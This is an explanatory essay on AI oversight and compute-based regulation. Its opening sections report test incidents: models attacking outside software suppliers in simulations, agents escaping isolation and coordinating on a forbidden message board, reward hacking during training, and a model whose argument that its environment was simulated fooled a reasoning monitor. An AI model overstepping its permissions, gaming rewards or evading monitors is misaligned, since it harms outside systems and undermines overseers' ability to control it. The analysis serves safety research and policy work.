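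On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that AISI gave the model hard security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed available by accident. Other AI models simulated everything outside the test, so no real system was at risk. A critical post on LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, puts the rate of malicious actions at up to 12% when it was unclear whether the model was allowed to use the internet.

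OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym that measures whether a model goes beyond its task when the task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra.

Both results could be right. OpenAI had increased training against the specific behaviours behind the incident, so its score may reflect a fix to a known fault, while AISI's test may have found a related fault in a less familiar setting. Judging unclear permission may also be harder than respecting an obvious limit. Neither result isolates the effect of thinking time, because both compare different models. Astra is also better at hacking than its predecessors, so some of the difference in AISI's test may come from attacks that earlier models lacked the skill to attempt.

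### What compute had to do with it

Four factors contributed to the break-ins, to different degrees:

| Factor | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Agents found and combined previously unknown flaws | Mostly basic techniques |
| Long runs | Misconduct rose with reasoning effort | Runs of 10 to 34 hours, with a momentum effect |
| Missing safeguards | Production protections and reasoning monitors off | Production cyber safeguards off |
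| Faulty tests | Weak isolation and tasks that may have been impossible | Internet open by mistake and limits not stated |

Capability was essential at OpenAI, where agents had to break out of a closed environment, but it mattered less at Anthropic, where the misconfiguration had already given the models internet access. A badly built test can therefore let a less capable model do harm that would otherwise require a more capable one.

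Thinking time clearly played a part at OpenAI. The company gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and those that used the most drove the incident. The longer OpenAI let a model work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its environment and join the message board. Task difficulty mattered too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

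(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A longer run can produce more misconduct even if the model's disposition never changes. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of breaking the rules in each million tokens. It will break them in 0.5% of runs of one million tokens, but in 39% of runs of 100 million (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Parallel runs have a similar effect. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.1% chance of discovering a forbidden channel, the chance that at least one found it would be 70%. An agent that found it could then tell all the others on a shared message board.

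A longer run gives a model more chances to break rules even if the risk per token is constant, but a model may also become more willing to break them as it works. OpenAI reports that its agents often turned to riskier methods over time, and Anthropic's momentum effect also suggests growing willingness, so both mechanisms probably contributed. Splitting a long run into short, fresh ones should reduce the total risk if the risk per token grows during the run, but not if it is constant.

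Training compute may also have contributed. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the environment increased during a reinforcement learning run that helped produce the internal model, because some of this behavior earned rewards. This is the kind of consistent error that Hägele and colleagues warned about. But Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not increase during reinforcement learning, and that more alignment training reduced it. Whether more reinforcement learning makes behavior worse depends largely on what it rewards.

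Safeguards had the largest measured effect. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. At Anthropic, the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

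The public evidence is not enough to determine more precisely how much each cause contributed. Hard tasks lead to long runs, so difficulty and thinking time tend to rise together. The internal OpenAI model was highly capable and had also learned to cheat in training, so the effects of its ability and its disposition are difficult to separate. To separate these causes, a developer would have to give the same model the same tasks with short and long budgets, with and without safeguards, and count violations per million tokens as well as per run. Neither company has published such a comparison.

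## Compute thresholds in law and the proposed alternatives

Lawmakers had to choose a sign of danger before most of these incidents happened, and they chose training compute. The main rules and proposals set very different levels:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | In force |
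| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public safety documents and incident reports | In force |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight | Proposal |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²³, post-training only | Ban | Proposal |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban | Proposal |

The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. Developers whose models exceed it must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users, suggests similar capabilities.

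President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

California used the same threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A company that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, becomes a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

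MIRI's limits are far stricter because its technical governance team wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

### Why regulators chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier, and that compute is easy to quantify, hard to avoid using, and possible for outsiders to verify. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model.

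The estimate takes only a few numbers:

training compute = chips × useful operations per second × seconds

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 25,000 chips about 116 days. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the thresholds correspond to the following costs:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
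| 10²² | 6,900 | $14,000–$28,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4–$2.8 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14–$28 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140–$280 million |

Few organisations can spend $140 million on one training run, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not affect universities and small companies. A threshold of 10²² would require a regulator to review runs that a single research grant could pay for.

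Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Other evidence should then determine what the developer has to do. Many errors are acceptable if the next step is a safety test, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold loses some time and money. Errors matter much more when crossing it triggers a ban. EU law is close to Heim and Koessler's approach, while MIRI's upper limit gives developers no chance to show that a model above it is harmless.

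### Why the same number means less each year

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the 6 × N × D formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³, a fifth as much. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

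Better algorithms cause much of this drift. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will fall below the EU's 10²⁵ line in about 15 months. At the lower estimate of 1.9-fold a year, the same drop will take about three and a half years. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction brings more developers under the rules, most of whom are doing harmless work.

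Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else used. Suppose a company generates 100 billion tokens with a trillion-parameter model and uses them to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on it takes another 6 × 10²¹. The EU Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data as training compute, but the total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model, and it is still only about a fiftieth of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

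Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that better algorithms also help the developers of the largest models. New abilities should therefore usually appear first in large runs, and a threshold set near the frontier will catch them when they are least familiar. But if an ability is still dangerous two years later, when many more developers can reproduce it below the threshold, protection has to come from outside defences or from a threshold low enough to cover all of those developers.

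### MIRI's limits and longer thinking

Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 counts the compute that users spend on a finished model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord described two ways around a training threshold. A developer could give a permitted model more time to think after release. It could also have a model think at length to produce high-quality training data, train a better model of similar size on that data, and repeat the process.

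Fernando Ruiloba Portilla examined both for MIRI in August 2026, as part of a fellowship, and his work does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. Using public test results, he grouped models by estimated training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach the same score. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

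Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) more inference for one order less training, but his two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate of one to two orders. The increase in computation is lower still, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters. If its size follows Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so 14 times the tokens take only about 4.5 times the operations.

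At either rate, a user could make up for a hundredfold shortfall in training compute with roughly 200 to 600 times more tokens, if the trade continued that far. Ruiloba Portilla argues that it doesn't, given the plateaus in his data. Models with more training compute also score higher at every budget. Training compute would therefore still limit ability, though the limit is higher than a test with a small budget suggests. He concludes that thresholds remain useful but should account for the gain from inference.

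He also compared two of OpenAI's open-weight models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token as the smaller model's, although the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. If this holds generally, then on hard tasks, which matter most for danger, long thinking is a poor substitute for training. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers one pair of models at two levels of reasoning effort.

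The plateaus are the weakest part of the answer. The tests behind them cover science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reading long documents. AISI's hacking exercises, where success comes closer to real harm, showed no such plateau. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, and his training compute figures for closed models are third-party estimates, which Anthropic has since described as generally too high for its own models.

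He finds Ord's other route harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly build models that are small for the amount of text they train on, which makes generating data with them cheap. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. The cost of running one broad set of benchmarks fell about 73-fold a year, though other averages of the same data range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. These trends make a cycle of thinking and retraining affordable, but public data is not enough to tell whether any company runs one.

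MIRI's ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP would restrict such a cycle but not prevent it. A developer could still train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens of worked reasoning in a single run, which is more text than OpenAI's agents wrote while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and its compute limits depend heavily on that restriction.

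### What the two lines catch in 2026

A few models with known or estimated training compute show how differently the rules apply:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI's limits on training runs | EU line, 10²⁵ | California line, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Below | Below |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 5.5 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Below | Below |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Below | Below |
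| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Below | Below |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Banned if above 10²⁴ | Unknown | Below |

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b have the same status under every rule, although the newer model can reason through problems that GPT-3 could not solve.

The last row poses the biggest problem for California's law, SB 53. The Act's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models in that row, although some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic's other duties would probably still apply, because a single model above the threshold makes it a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5. A rival that kept every model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under the Act, however capable its models were.

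The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations still covers any of those models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic has not said how many are in that range, and some could be below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only if it has other evidence of what the model can do.

The disclosure is more troubling for international agreements. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would share their algorithms openly while inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, more clusters are large enough to be dangerous, and a secret project is easier to hide. Another commenter concluded that a pause under the plan could not last as long.

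Nesov replies that the answer depends entirely on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's new methods cut that by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. These figures are one commentator's guesses, but they show that Anthropic's disclosure does not make inspection useless, because a run of that size still takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

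### A limit on pretraining loss

A limit on loss would account for better algorithms directly. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold would not reflect the change, but a loss limit would still apply at the same point. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. He wants them to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after meeting a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to the present practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

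In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage that comes closest to naming a number. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to work less well and models to recognise tests more often.

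OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would enter that range in two and a half months and reach its lower end in four. At the pre-2026 rate, entering the range would have taken about a year and a half. A limit in this range would therefore have to take effect within months.

Kaplan also wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he objects to basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his three reasons. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers could easily make their loss look worse. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands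 of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, quantifies the first objection. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and estimated that ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so that a year's progress would take about 23 months.

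Even that may be too hopeful, because Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit, developers would move money and researchers to the methods it still allowed. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. But a slowdown of that size would still help a developer trying to finish a better monitoring system first.

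The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that a developer could game a loss measurement with a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, since −ln 0 is infinite. A developer could also game the measurement more subtly, by making a model assign 10% of its probability to a meaningless token at every step. This would raise its loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which is almost enough to bring GPT-6.2 Astra's loss up to GPT-4.5's. An auditor who inspected the model's predictions would spot this quickly and could correct for it.

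Some cases would be unclear even to a competent auditor. In their analysis for the project, Larsen and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or uses data that happens to raise the measured loss. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a short extra round of training to bring out hidden abilities. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time.

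Comparing models from different companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models seem closer to any common limit. Measuring the loss per character of the same text removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts. Ivanov found that his estimate was nearly the same whether he used code, web pages or other writing.

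The AI Futures Project worries more about stored-up progress. Under a limit on loss, companies would keep discovering better training methods without fully using them. Somebody could steal or leak these methods. If one company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, AI capabilities could rise very quickly, even though the limit was meant to keep progress gradual.

Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up some potential for a later rush, and that a delay does harm only if the harm from that rush outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Some limits might also last, or end in stages. On reinforcement learning, they go further than Kaplan. They find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal,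 because a first agreed standard could be extended to cover later training. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining.

Their replies to the objections about gaming and incompleteness are convincing if companies adopt loss as one of several measures, but much less so if it is the only one. Kaplan and Pachocki have similar views on this. Pachocki's wording includes other measurements, and Kaplan wants developers to track loss together with the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

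The reactions Mowshowitz recorded were mostly favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure to track and build limits around. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the proposal to a White House accord in which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards. No company has yet committed to a specific number.

### Moving compute away from capability research

Limiting the share of compute a company uses to make AI more capable would avoid having to decide how large one run may be or how to score its result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the person or program responsible, and the code or data involved. It would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two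 weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

In their example, a company without limits spends 66% of its compute on capability research. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The capability share includes experiments, data generation, training and the company's own use of AI for any of these, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a large run into small ones or moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research.

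However, limiting the share of compute spent on capability research does not cap the amount. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% reduces the amount by a factor of 3.3, but if the company's total compute doubled every year, the amount would be back at its old level in about 21 months. The rule also lets a company build up compute that it could switch back to research overnight, just as a limit on loss lets it build up algorithms.

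Checking the labels would be the hard part in practice. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. If 10% of the compute labelled as outside that category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the figure were 2%, the sample would include no such project more often than not. The auditor would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, and a company could do some of its research on chips it never reported.

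Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. They recommend starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving the figures to a channel with real penalties, such as financial disclosures. California's compute threshold would then help decide which companies report, even if it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

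Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, together with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to verify such figures. Any limit on how compute is allocated would require this kind of reporting, though reporting an allocation is much easier than agreeing to change it.

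### Tests that state their thinking budget

None of these limits covers a user giving a finished model far more time than its developer did. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argued in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety, because performance increasingly depends on the compute used during the test. He proposed that evaluators publish performance as a curve against compute, and that developers revise their safety frameworks to cover realistic use with large compute budgets.

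The token budget used in testing could decide whether a model passes. In AISI's illustrative example, a larger token budget raises a model's success rate from 5% to 30%. If a framework required stronger safeguards at 10%, the model would need them only when tested at the larger budget. A developer who can set the budget could therefore in effect choose the result. METR notes that scores are still usually reported at one fixed level of spending.

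A rule would have to define a realistic budget, which depends on who might misuse the model and when. For a closed model, the developer can repeat the test as prices fall and tighten access if necessary. An open-weight model needs to be tested with a much larger budget from the start.

A further difficulty, according to Tillman (2026) in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, is that some models keep improving with extra compute well beyond the most they used on a single task in training, which he calls compute extrapolation. Users may be the first to run such a model at a budget where a dangerous ability appears. Other models stop benefiting at that training maximum, so the developer has already seen them work at their most useful budget. Tillman considers compute extrapolation a recent development and expects developers to get better at achieving it.

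A published curve would at least show whether performance was still rising when the test ended. If it was, the developer has not found the model's limit, and a regulator could require a longer test or stronger safeguards before release. This rule would work only after training, so it could not replace an early filter. The EU Act already requires developers above 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate their models, and the Commission could leave that threshold unchanged and ask them to state the thinking budget as well.
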